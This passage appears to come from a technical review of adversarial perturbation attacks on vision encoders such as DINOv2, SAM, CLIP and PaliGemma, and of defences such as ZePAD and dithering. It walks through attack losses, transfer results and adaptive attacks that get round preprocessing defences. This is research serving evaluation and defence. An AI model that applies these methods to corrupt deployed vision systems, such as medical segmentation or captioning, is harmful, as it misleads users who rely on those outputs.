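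The defence is also limited to certain tasks. Nearly all the tests are on classification, where each encoder can produce class probabilities and the system can compare their confidence. Lei and colleagues added one retrieval test on house numbers, where accuracy on attacked images rose from 57.76% to 78.02%. They left out detection and segmentation because such models often use several of the encoder's intermediate layers, so swapping the encoder would probably harm performance. They leave SAM to future work. PAP and DTA had already damaged detectors and segmentation models by then, so some known targets lack this protection.

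### What the attacker was allowed to know

In the main experiments, the attacker computed a pattern on one public encoder, and ZePAD then combined a hardened version of that encoder with two others that the attacker had not used. An adaptive attack on the whole system would be a stronger test. Lei and colleagues came closest to this with a setting they call "white-box", where the attacker has both public encoders but not the local one. They did not report an attack on all three branches together or on the weighted vote.

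Even the attacker with both encoders may not have used them well. Average robust accuracy was higher against this attacker than in the main experiments on four of the six datasets, for example 80.73% compared with 74.93% on traffic signs. The two experiments used different pairs of encoders, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Still, an attacker with more information should normally do more damage, and if it doesn't, the attack is probably weaker than it could be. The defence did worse in some settings, such as with one pair of encoders on ImageNet20, where robust accuracy was 30.75%.

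An adaptive attacker would not necessarily need a copy of the local encoder. SimCLR is a public method, so the attacker could train a substitute on similar images and look for a perturbation that moves the features of all three encoders at once. AdvEncoder's attack reportedly transfers between encoders trained with different methods, which suggests that these encoders share some weaknesses. However, combining three encoders without any adversarial fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 35.46% to 59.40% in the ANIMALS10 experiment, so diversity does make a simple attack harder.

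Voting by confidence is unlikely to stop such an attacker. Lei and colleagues argue mathematically that each branch is more confident on images like those it trained on, but their argument covers only images drawn from the training distributions. An attacker can choose other images, including ones on which a branch is confident and wrong. The vote also helped little in their tests. On CIFAR10 with five encoders, weighting by confidence gave a robust accuracy of 77.74%, compared with 75.84% for a plain average of the three branches. Clean accuracy was practically the same.

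A further experiment used CLIP encoders in the hardened branches and reached robust accuracies of 80.32% on CIFAR10 and 92.11% on STL10. As described, those branches used two versions of CLIP, while the attack still targeted the small encoders that CLIP was supposed to protect. If so, the system no longer contained the encoder that the attacker had studied, and the result mainly shows that patterns made for a small ResNet18 transfer poorly to CLIP.

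Robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. When Lei and colleagues raised the budget from 10/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR10, it fell from 79.46% to 57.75%. All five attacks in their tests, like the five in the main tests of Gen-AF, use one fixed pattern for every image. Resistance to such patterns may not extend to perturbations computed for each image, as Zheng and colleagues found when they adversarially fine-tuned an AugReg encoder for CIFAR10 using PAP. The model kept 97.89% accuracy against PAP but only 26.25% against DTA. Training on DTA instead gave 87.75% against DTA and 90.52% against PAP, but lowered clean accuracy from 97.69% to 90.5%.

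## One altered image against several tasks on DINOv2

The experiments on fine-tuned encoders mostly measured damage to classifiers. But one altered image might also break applications that have nothing in common except their encoder, which would make the encoder a single point of failure. Pulfer and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 by attaching heads for different tasks to the frozen encoder and computing each perturbation from the encoder's features alone.

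### Lowering the similarity of centred features

The attack makes a separate perturbation for each image:

1. Run a set of ordinary images through the encoder and average their features. Call this average μ.
2. Compute the features of the image to be attacked and subtract μ.
3. Do the same for the altered image, which at the start is identical to the original.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two results, L = cos( f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ ).
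5. Change the pixels by projected gradient descent so that L falls, and repeat from step 3, 50 times in all.

Centring, or subtracting the mean, matters because some encoders' features all lie on the same side of zero. Suppose the average feature vector is (10, 10) and two unrelated images have the features (11, 10) and (10, 11). Their cosine similarity is about 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. After centring, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the similarity is 0. In practice, centring helped less than in this example. It lowered accuracy on attacked images from 9.2% to 6.2% with an MAE encoder, and by at most half a point with DINO, DINOv2 and MSN, another self-supervised method.

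Pulfer and colleagues compared attacks at equal image quality, which limited the changes more tightly than their budget of 8/255. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel value. At their target of 40 decibels (dB), the typical change is about 2.55 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

Besides its patch tokens, DINOv2 outputs a class token, which summarises the whole image. The attacker can lower the similarity of the class token, the patch tokens or both.

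### Measuring the attack against one made for the task

Pulfer and colleagues trained a classification head and a segmentation head on PascalVOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects. They compared the downstream-agnostic attack with attacks that used the head and its loss. The segmentation score is the mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels labeled as that class in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number labeled as that class in either one. The results are averaged over the classes.

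| Attack | Classification, ViT-S | Segmentation, ViT-S | Classification, ViT-B | Segmentation, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Made for classification | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Made for segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

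*Accuracy and segmentation score in %, for the small (ViT-S) and base (ViT-B) versions of DINOv2, at 40 dB*

To compare tasks with different scores, the paper defines the relative efficiency of an attack:

η = 100 · (score under this attack − clean score) / (score under the attack made for the task − clean score)

A value of 0% means that the attack has no effect, and 100% means that it does as much damage as an attack made for that task. For the class-token attack on segmentation with ViT-S,

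η = 100 · (19.2 − 81.4) / (9.2 − 81.4) = 100 · (−62.2) / (−72.2) ≈ 86%

The patch-token attack reached 97% on the same task and 102% with ViT-B. Values above 100% are possible because the task-specific attack is only the best that 50 steps of gradient descent could find. An attacker who knows nothing about the head therefore does almost as well as one who knows it, at least when the encoder is frozen.

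The class-token attack nearly reversed the class token, lowering its similarity to the original to −0.8, compared with −0.3 for the patch-token attack. Yet the patch-token attack reduced classification accuracy more. Either the classification head also uses patch tokens, or how far features move is a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls.

Attacks on the last layer did the most damage, and attacks on middle layers the least. Attacking the patch tokens of layer 5 left accuracy at 72.6%. Attacks on fine-tuned models often worked best on earlier layers, but a head on a frozen encoder receives the same last-layer features that the attacker computes.

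### Why an attack made for one task may miss another

An attack on a particular head follows the gradient

∇ₓL = Jᵀ · ∇_z L

where J records how each feature responds to each pixel, and ∇_z L records how the head's loss responds to each feature. The second factor belongs to that head alone, so gradient descent has no reason to disturb features that only another head uses.

The results in Pulfer and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that attacks made for one task have limited effect on others. The attack made for segmentation fits that conclusion, since the classifier still recognised 40.6% of the images. But the attack made for classification lowered the segmentation score to 19.8 with ViT-S, almost as low as the class-token attack did. With ViT-B, it damaged segmentation more than the class-token attack did.

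The scoring probably explains part of this, because a region with the right outline but the wrong label counts as an error. In four of the six examples the paper shows, the attack on classification changed the predicted class but left the outlines nearly intact. Such an attack might do little harm to an application that needs only the outline of an obstacle. The design of the segmentation head may also matter. In the paper's transfer tests, the head takes the class token together with every patch token as input, so damage to the class token can affect every pixel.

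### Retrieval, captions and questions

The downstream-agnostic attack also broke image retrieval. On the easy queries for photographs of Oxford buildings, it lowered the small DINOv2 model's mean average precision from 82.1% to 0.6%. The giant version, ViT-G, has over 50 times as many parameters but fell almost as far, from 85.2% to 7.4%. The attack also lowered CLIP's accuracy in classifying images by text labels from 55.95% to 0.03%.

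Google's PaliGemma, which answers questions about images and writes captions, joins an image encoder, SigLIP, to a language model, Gemma. Pulfer and colleagues computed the perturbation by attacking only SigLIP, without running the much larger Gemma.

| Image quality | Typical pixel change | Caption score (CIDEr) | Yes/no questions | Counting questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
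| Unaltered | 0 | 131.4 | 95.9% | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 45 dB | 1.4 | 33.0 | 83.4% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| 40 dB | 2.55 | 16.4 | 76.0% | 38.7% | 41.6% |
| 35 dB | 4.5 | 3.6 | 67.5% | 25.6% | 28.5% |

*PaliGemma under attack. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.*

Under attack, the captions were fluent but wrong. A photograph of three dogs sniffing the ground near a fire hydrant produced a caption about a cat eating a mouse on a table. A person reading only the text would have no reason to suspect an attack. The yes/no scores look better than the others partly because guessing would get about half the answers right.

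### Transfer between encoders

All of these results assume that the attacker has the same encoder as the victim. Pulfer and colleagues also computed perturbations on each of 18 vision transformers and tested them on all 18. Besides DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, the models came from CAE, MSN, I-JEPA and iBOT, four other methods that learn from partly hidden images. The researchers trained a linear classification head for each encoder and tested it on ImageNette, which has ten easily distinguished classes. Pulfer and colleagues published the full results in the paper's supplement. The four base-size models for which they also give clean accuracy show how specific the attack is:

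| Perturbation computed on | DINO | DINOv2 | MAE | MSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0 | 90.5 | 71.5 | 85.8 |
| DINO | 5.4 | 88.0 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.6 | 0.2 | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| MAE | 84.1 | 90.5 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| MSN | 64.6 | 88.7 | 60.5 | 9.9 |

*Accuracy in % of the ViT-B encoder named at the top of each column*

Perturbations computed on MAE had no effect on DINOv2, and those computed on DINOv2 had none on MSN. Attacks also transferred weakly between DINO and DINOv2 in both directions, despite the models' similar names and related training methods. Transfer between DINO and MSN was stronger, at roughly 20 points.

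Sharing a training method helped, though not always. A perturbation computed on the base MAE model left the huge one with 81.5% accuracy, about the same as perturbations from unrelated encoders. Within the DINOv2 family, the direction of transfer mattered:

| Perturbation computed on | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.4 | 82.6 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 0.2 | 81.4 | 84.9 |
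| ViT-L | 79.0 | 70.9 | 1.0 | 68.2 |
| ViT-G | 73.7 | 57.1 | 39.3 | 1.5 |
| Least harmful encoder outside the family | 84.3 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 93.5 |

*Accuracy in % of the DINOv2 version named at the top of each column*

A perturbation computed on the small model barely affected the large and giant ones, but one computed on the giant model cut the large model's accuracy to 39.3%. Pulfer and colleagues found no clear pattern in which pairs transfer. One possible explanation for DINOv2 is that the smaller models learned some of the giant model's weaknesses when Meta trained them to imitate it. If so, an attacker who doesn't know the target model's size should compute the perturbation on the largest version.

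Some of the weak transfer comes from the attack method. In another test, the researchers allowed a typical change of about 6.4 steps (32 dB) and used the base iBOT model as the surrogate. With plain gradient descent, DINOv2 still had 85.5% accuracy, compared with 86.6% at 40 dB. The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA) makes several copies of the image, randomly flips, rotates or resizes blocks within each copy, and averages the gradients. A perturbation that works on all these copies depends less on the details of one network. With SIA, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 39.2%, and that of the base MSN model to 17.9%. Switching to SIA mattered much more than allowing a larger change, and the results at 40 dB with plain gradient descent underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

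Fine-tuning the same encoder also weakened the attack, but how much depended on the method. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet and attacked it with perturbations computed on the public version. Accuracy on the attacked images was 10.4% with LoRA and 92.4% with full fine-tuning. MAE and MSN showed the same contrast. Zheng and colleagues, however, reported attack success rates above 90% after full fine-tuning. Their perturbations were larger and targeted selected layers, and their downstream datasets included small ones such as CIFAR10. Training on all of ImageNet probably moves the weights much further from the public version than training on a small dataset does.

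### Attacking where the encoder looks

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, added a second target to the objective. In a vision transformer, each token updates itself with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights are called attention:

A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d )

For each token, Q holds its query and K holds its key, each a list of d numbers. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 in each row. A row of A shows how much one token draws on each of the others.

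The attack lowers the overlap between the attention for the original image and for the altered one. It measures this overlap by multiplying the two sets of last-layer attention weights entry by entry, leaving out the class token, and averaging the products. Suppose a token's weights on three patches are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the original image. Their squares add up to 0.54. If the perturbation shifts the token's attention from the first patch to the third, changing the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the products of the old and new weights add up to only 0.18.

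The full loss adds a term for the encoder's final features, or embedding, and rescales it at every step so that the two terms are equal in size. As printed, the formula minimises the distance between the original and altered embeddings, which would work against the attack. The text describes pushing the two embeddings apart, and the results fit that, so the sign in the formula is probably wrong.

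| Task and encoder | No attack | Attention only | Embedding only | Both | Attack made for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, attack success, ViT-B/16 | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Captions (CIDEr), BLIP-2 | 1.291 | 0.079 | 0.194 | 0.072 | – |
| Segmentation score, DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.450 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Depth error, DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 2.74 |

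*The budget was 2/255 for classification and 8/255 for the other tasks. A higher depth error means more damage.*

Silva and colleagues conclude that attacking the embedding does more harm to tasks that depend on the overall content of an image, while attacking attention does more harm to tasks that depend on spatial detail. Their CLIP retrieval results are consistent with the first claim. On altered Flickr30K images, the correct caption dropped out of the top ten 97.36% of the time with the embedding attack and 74.80% with the attention attack. The evidence for the spatial tasks is weaker. Both attacks nearly destroyed segmentation, leaving little room for a difference, and their depth errors on the smaller DINOv2 model were close, at 1.50 and 1.44. The choice of tokens may also contribute to the effect on spatial tasks, because the attention loss covers only patch tokens, and Pulfer and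 colleagues had found that attacking patch tokens damages segmentation more than attacking the class token.

Depth estimation is also the task where knowing the head helped the attacker most. On ViT-B, the attention attack raised the depth error by 0.89, while the attack made for depth raised it by 2.28. By Pulfer and colleagues' measure, that is a relative efficiency of 39%, well below the near-perfect figures for classification and segmentation.

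The attention attack transferred poorly to other encoders. Perturbations computed on CLIP's vision transformer displaced the correct caption from first place only 2.40% of the time in ALBEF, another image-text model, and 6.39% of the time in a version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder.

### Rounding the pixels before the encoder sees them

Developers who want to keep an encoder frozen cannot harden it as Gen-AF and ZePAD do, but they can change the image before it reaches the encoder. Pulfer and colleagues had conceded that their perturbations stop working when the image is resized or flipped. Four of those five researchers later developed a defence that changes the image before encoding, described in *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026).

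Dithering is an old printing technique that imitates many shades with a few. The Floyd-Steinberg method processes pixels from left to right and top to bottom. It rounds each value to the nearest of K permitted levels and passes the rounding error on to unprocessed neighbours. With K = 3, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, which is 27.5 too high, so the method subtracts a total of 27.5 from four neighbours: 7/16 of it from the pixel on the right, 5/16 from the one below, and 3/16 and 1/16 from the two diagonal ones below. This keeps the average brightness of the area about the same.

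If an attacker had raised that value from 100 to 103, it would still become 127.5. The change would only slightly reduce the correction spread over four neighbours, which the method then rounds in turn. Perturbations depend on precise patterns across nearby pixels, and dithering breaks these up.

*Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), by Lo and Patel, had already used dithering as a defence. According to Belousov and colleagues, earlier dithering defences used only two levels, on small grey images, with a network trained from scratch on dithered images. The 2026 paper dithers each colour channel to between 2 and 20 levels, optionally blurs the result to smooth out the dots, and passes it to an unchanged encoder.

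The attacker had the encoder and the head but did not know about the defence. The budget was 3/255, which gives an image quality of about 40 dB. SIA was the strongest attack. It suits this test because it searches for perturbations that survive changes to the image.

| Processing | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89 → 0.39 | 79.26 → 21.26 | 0.55 → 4.11 | 84.46 → 0.63 |
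| JPEG compression | 94.63 → 2.75 | 78.56 → 25.63 | 0.57 → 3.62 | 84.62 → 12.8 |
| Blur | 90.83 → 69.72 | 71.16 → 57.53 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 82.08 → 75.08 |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 80.60 → 79.42 | 61.30 → 61.51 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 62.03 → 58.2 |
| Plain rounding, K = 3 | 85.85 → 65.66 | 64.08 → 51.96 | 0.74 → 0.97 | 77.65 → 70.4 |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 91.74 → 75.23 | 72.97 → 60.83 | 0.59 → 0.87 | 77.12 → 72.03 |
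| Dithering, K = 3, and blur | 90.83 → 79.55 | 72.12 → 64.58 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 77.14 → 71.66 |

*DINOv2 ViT-S, clean images → images attacked with SIA. Diffusion denoising uses an image-generating network to remove noise.*

The number of levels, K, must be low enough to disrupt the perturbation but high enough to preserve accuracy on clean images. With K = 2 and no blur, accuracy on clean images was only 27.52%, while K = 20 left the perturbation almost intact. At K = 3, dithering did better than plain rounding on both clean and attacked images in nearly every case, so spreading the error helps.

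Dithering with blur lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points in classification and 7 in segmentation and retrieval. Strong diffusion denoising gave similar resistance in classification but lowered clean accuracy by 14, 18 and 22 points on the three tasks. Blur alone was a stronger alternative. It did better than dithering with blur on retrieval, for both clean and attacked images, and the two were almost equal in classification against ordinary projected gradient descent, at 88.60% and 88.99%. Adding dithering to blur helped mainly against SIA, where it added about 10 points in classification and 7 in segmentation. The paper reports that dithering ranked first or second in 15 of 16 combinations of task and attack, but this counts the best of many dithering settings for each combination, and a developer has to choose one.

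Larger encoders tolerated dithering better in retrieval, the only task tested on them. DINOv2's ViT-L scored 88.91% on clean images without a defence. With K = 3 and no blur, it scored 88.58% on clean images and 88.85% under SIA. Adding blur lowered the score under attack to 83.18%, so the best setting for a small encoder may be wrong for a large one.

This defence suits PaliGemma because retraining its frozen SigLIP encoder could break the match between image features and the language model. The SIA attack again targeted SigLIP's features and cut accuracy on open-ended questions from 77.12% to 32.70%. Dithering with K = 3 raised it to 62.15%. On counting questions, dithering raised accuracy under attack from 32.44% to 55.90%. Dithering lowered performance on clean images more than it did for classification with DINOv2. Counting accuracy fell from 72.69% to 62.88%, and the SPICE caption score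 fell from 24.85 to 19.26. Blur alone protected captions and open-ended questions almost as well, but it reduced accuracy on clean questions more.

### An attacker who knows about the dithering

Rounding trivially blocks the usual attack because a small change to a pixel normally leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Belousov and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive attack with a "straight-through estimator", which rounds the image before it enters the encoder but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. They tried five settings for the number of rounding levels, applied the rounding at every step or at half of the steps on average, and reported the worst result for the defence.

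| Processing | SIA, unaware of the defence | SIA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Dithering, K = 3, and blur | 79.55% | 77.33% |
| Dithering, K = 4 | 55.44% | 45.87% |
| Dithering, K = 4, and blur | 77.72% | 75.62% |

*Classification accuracy with DINOv2 ViT-S*

The result for blur alone casts doubt on the paper's conclusion, drawn from a loss of about 2 points, that the defence holds even in the worst case. Blurring replaces each pixel with a fixed weighted average of its surroundings, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly and treat the blur and the encoder as one network. Blur weakens fine patterns but lets smooth ones through. An attack that took the blur into account would probably push accuracy far below 67.37%, since the ordinary attack reduces the undefended model's accuracy to almost zero. The adaptive attack seems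 to have accounted for the rounding but ignored the blur, the step that made dithering look so resistant.

Another result points to the same problem. When the attacker rounded to three levels at every step, as the defence does, accuracy was 89.91%, about 10 points higher than against an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. On the undefended model, rounding at every step raised accuracy from 0.39% to 91.61%. Belousov and colleagues explain that rounding at every step restricts the search too much. That is plausible, but it means the straight-through gradients were of little use in this setting, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the defence works. A better test would differentiate through the blur exactly and use a smoother approximation of the dithering. Until someone runs it, the adaptive figures are best read as an upper limit on the accuracy that the defence can guarantee.

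## From public SAM to private medical, shadow and camouflage models

In most of the DINOv2 experiments, the victim's encoder was identical to the attacker's copy. Xia and colleagues designed UMI-GRAT ("universal meta-initialized and gradient robust adversarial attack") to attack applications whose developers have adapted SAM's encoder to a new task. They tested it on models that outline organs in CT scans, shadows in photographs, and camouflaged objects such as animals.

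The attacker has the public SAM and the image to be altered, but not the victim's weights, training data or task. With f_τ for the private model, L_τ for its loss and x for the image, the attacker wants to

maximise L_τ( f_τ(x), f_τ(x + δ) ), with no pixel of δ above ε

but must compute δ from x and the public model alone. A person who holds a CT scan could guess what the application does, but the attack makes no use of such a guess. It works only on the features of SAM's image encoder.

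### The three private models

The medical model is SAMed, from *Customized Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang and Liu, 2023). Zhang and Liu built it because SAM cannot tell which organ a region belongs to. They froze the encoder of SAM's smallest version, ViT-B, and added LoRA matrices of rank 4 to the query and value computations in every layer. They also trained the mask decoder to output one mask per organ. The trained parts amount to only 5.25% of the original model's size, but adapting the encoder as well as the decoder raised the score on the main measure to 81.88, from 67.95 with decoder training alone.

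The shadow and camouflage models come from *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which freezes the encoder of SAM's largest version, ViT-H. It gives each layer a small adapter that receives the image's patch embedding and high-frequency content and adds a correction to the layer.

Xia and colleagues write that the decoders in all three models were fully retrained. This is true in that training could change all their weights, but Chen and colleagues started from SAM's decoder weights, and Zhang and Liu describe fine-tuning the decoder. The victim models may therefore resemble public SAM more closely than that description suggests.

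### How to score a mask

Each task has its own measures. For the CT scans, the main one is the Dice score, which compares the predicted region A with the true region B:

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If an organ covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 800, of which 720 are correct, the score is 1,440/1,800, or 80%. The second measure, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other, so a single stray fragment can raise it sharply. Zhang and Liu average both measures over eight abdominal organs.

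Shadow detection uses the balance error rate (BER), which Xia and colleagues call the "bit error rate". BER is the average of the percentage of shadow pixels that the model misses and the percentage of other pixels that it wrongly marks as shadow. A model that misses 10% of the shadow pixels and wrongly marks 2% of the others has a BER of 6. Marking every pixel as shadow or guessing at random gives a BER of 50.

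For camouflage, the structure measure Sα runs from 0 to 1 and combines comparisons of the whole object and of separate image regions. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between predicted and true pixel values, where 1 means object and 0 means background. An attacker wants to lower Dice and Sα and raise the other three.

### Why the public gradient points the wrong way

The obvious attack maximises the distance between the features of the original and the altered image on public SAM. Xia and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes this attack's gradient misleading. They treat the encoder as a chain of m layers, in which layer i turns the previous output yⁱ⁻¹ into yⁱ = fⁱ(yⁱ⁻¹). Fine-tuning adds an unknown change hⁱ to each layer:

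yⁱ = fⁱ(yⁱ⁻¹) + hⁱ(yⁱ⁻¹)

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is a product of one factor per layer. An attacker with the private model would use the factors ∇fⁱ + ∇hⁱ, but an attacker with only the public model has ∇fⁱ. The difference between the two directions is

∇L · [ ∏ (∇fⁱ + ∇hⁱ) − ∏ ∇fⁱ ]

Suppose a model has two layers and takes one pixel as input. On the public model, the layers have slopes of 1 and 0.5, so the overall slope is 0.5 and the attacker brightens the pixel to raise the loss. If fine-tuning changes the slopes by −0.2 and −0.7, the victim's overall slope is 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16, so brightening the pixel lowers the loss instead. Since the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, it takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction.

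The formula shows that fine-tuning can cause a deviation, but it does not estimate how large the deviation is. It also simplifies the problem by evaluating both products at the victim model's internal values, although the public model produces its own values. For the shadow and camouflage models, it also omits the path that gives their adapters information taken directly from the image, because hⁱ depends only on the previous layer's output.

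Xia and colleagues also looked for the deviation in practice. They computed perturbations for CT scans with full access to public SAM, did the same with the medical model, and measured how similar the two sets were. The two sets were more similar when the researchers used their own loss than when they used two existing attacks.

### A starting pattern learned in advance

UMI-GRAT begins from a pattern that already disturbs SAM on many images, in the hope that the weakness behind it survives fine-tuning. The pattern should also be easy to improve, so that a few further steps turn it into a strong attack on any particular image. The attacker learns it with Reptile, a meta-learning rule, meaning a rule for finding a starting point from which later optimisation goes quickly:

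1. Make two copies of the current pattern δ.
2. Update the first copy, δ₁, with five gradient steps that push a training image's features as far as possible from their normal values.
3. Update the second copy, δ₂, by the smallest change that moves the image's features past a fixed threshold.
4. Move the pattern towards both copies:

δ ← δ + η · ½ [ (δ₁ − δ) + (δ₂ − δ) ]

The researchers set η to 1, so the new pattern is the average of the two copies. If a pixel of δ starts at 2 and ends at 6 in one copy and 3 in the other, its new value is 4.5.

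The attacker would ideally learn the pattern on the private model's images, but does not have them. Xia and colleagues instead used 20,000 ordinary images, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B, the dataset behind SAM, and made seven passes over them with the ViT-H encoder. The attacker needs to do this training only once.

For each new image, the attacker first makes one adjustment of up to 4 steps per pixel, intended to bring the image's average features closer to those of natural images, on which the pattern works. (The printed algorithm adds the gradient's sign, which would move them further apart, so anyone reimplementing the attack should check this step.) The attacker then adds the learned pattern to this adjustment, clips the sum to the budget, and starts the main attack from the result.

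### Adding noise from earlier layers

The second remedy replaces the loss. The attacker cannot know ∇hⁱ, so Xia and colleagues imitate it with random multiples of the public gradient, εᵢ · ∇fⁱ, where εᵢ is Gaussian noise. From this they arrive at the "gradient robust loss". With Δⁱ for the difference that the perturbation makes to the output of layer i,

L = ‖ Δᵐ + 1/(m − 1) · Σ εᵢ Δⁱ ‖

where the sum runs over all layers before the last. Take three layers with one feature each, and suppose the perturbation shifts them by 2, −1 and 4. If the noise values are 0.5 and −1, the loss is |4 + ½ · (1 + 1)| = 5. The plain feature distance would be 4. Another draw of noise would give the earlier layers different weights, so the attacker's search depends less on the exact path from the pixels to the final features.

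This loss does not follow strictly from the chain rule. An exact first-order expansion would keep the gradients of all m layers in every noise term, but the paper's version drops those of layer i and later layers. The loss is therefore better understood as a heuristic that the formula suggests.

There is a second way to read it. If the noise values are independent with an average of zero, and the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the average of the squared loss is

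‖Δᵐ‖² + σ²/(m − 1)² · Σ ‖Δⁱ‖²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. So on average the attack gains from disturbing every layer, whether or not the noise resembles fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues had similarly found that attacks on well-chosen inner layers transfer best to fine-tuned classifiers. A version of the loss with fixed weights in place of noise would help to separate the two explanations, but Xia and colleagues did not report one.

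### Damage to each task

All attacks in the comparison had a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale and ran for 10 steps of size 2. UMI-GRAT used MI-FGSM, the momentum method, to update the perturbation. The alternatives were:

- plain MI-FGSM;
- DMI-FGSM, which randomly transforms the input at each step;
- BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image;
- PGN, which combines gradients from several nearby versions of the image to find a region where the loss stays high;
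- ILPD, which first runs an ordinary attack to find a promising direction for the inner features and then pushes them along it.

COD10K, CAMO and CHAMELEON are three collections of camouflage images.

| Attack | CT scans, Dice | CT scans, Hausdorff | Shadow, BER | COD10K, Sα | CAMO, Sα | CHAMELEON, Sα |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 20.64 | 1.43 | 0.883 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 64.42 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.352 |
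| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 74.20 | 4.39 | 0.435 | 0.395 | 0.416 |
| PGN | 43.15 | 58.03 | 5.16 | 0.368 | 0.336 | 0.340 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 94.48 | 5.20 | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.402 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 65.98 | 4.40 | 0.366 | 0.310 | 0.327 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 111.87 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.329 | 0.332 |
| UMI-GRAT with PGN | 9.62 | 115.87 | 33.98 | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.332 |
| UMI-GRAT with ILPD | 3.52 | 121.89 | 15.56 | 0.349 | 0.321 | 0.315 |

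On CT scans, UMI-GRAT left almost no overlap between predicted and true organs. Plain MI-FGSM halved the Dice score, which measures this overlap, and the best alternative, BSR, reduced the score to about a third of normal.

The shadow model held up better. UMI-GRAT alone raised its BER to 12.46, nearly nine times the normal error, but the model still labels most pixels correctly. Combining UMI-GRAT with PGN raised the BER to 33.98, not far from the 40.51 that Chen and colleagues measured for SAM without any adaptation to shadows. The 33.98 may be unusually high, however. When Xia and colleagues repeated the attacks with five random seeds on a subset of the images, the same combination reached only 16.41, with a standard deviation of 0.79. UMI-GRAT alone reached 10.10 on that subset, fairly close to its main result of 12.46.

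Every attack worked on the camouflage model, and the differences between them were small. MI-FGSM lowered Sα on COD10K from 0.883 to 0.372, and UMI-GRAT lowered it to 0.360. Both scores are far below the 0.783 that Chen and colleagues report for unadapted SAM. On CAMO, ILPD did more damage than UMI-GRAT. On CHAMELEON, ILPD did slightly more damage by Sα, while UMI-GRAT did the most by mean absolute error (0.293, against 0.287 for ILPD). The paper's claim that UMI-GRAT had the best result on CHAMELEON is therefore true only for mean absolute error.

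UMI-GRAT did better in the repeated runs on the subset. It lowered Sα on COD10K to 0.29, compared with 0.35 for ILPD, and had the lowest Sα of the individual attacks on CAMO, at 0.31. The standard deviations were 0.01 or less. The order of the attacks on CAMO depends on which images the test includes, so the camouflage results do not support a firm ranking.

UMI-GRAT is also fast. It took 0.36 seconds to alter one image on a single GPU, compared with 0.32 for MI-FGSM, 2.91 for BSR and 3.96 for PGN. These times exclude learning the starting pattern.

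### Which remedy did the work

The researchers also added each remedy separately to MI-FGSM and to PGN.

| Base attack | Added to it | CT scans, Dice | Shadow, BER | COD10K, Sα |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | nothing | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| MI-FGSM | learned start | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 |
| MI-FGSM | noise-weighted loss | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 |
| MI-FGSM | both | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |
| PGN | nothing | 43.15 | 5.16 | 0.368 |
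| PGN | learned start | 41.13 | 6.46 | 0.352 |
| PGN | noise-weighted loss | 15.51 | 10.36 | 0.363 |
| PGN | both | 9.62 | 33.98 | 0.358 |

On CT scans, nearly all of the attack's effect comes from the new loss. The loss alone lowered the Dice score from 40.83 to 6.34, while the learned start alone lowered it by only 3.29 points. Skipping the seven passes over 20,000 images used to learn that start would weaken the attack on these scans very little.

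For shadows, combining the two remedies raises the BER by more than the sum of their separate gains. When added to MI-FGSM, the learned start raised the BER by 0.41 and the new loss by 3.76, but together they raised it by 8.15. This may be because the starting pattern puts the search in a region that ten steps from the original image would not reach, and the new loss then keeps the later steps useful against the private model. The combined increase is much larger with PGN, but it depends on the same 33.98 that the repeated runs did not reproduce.

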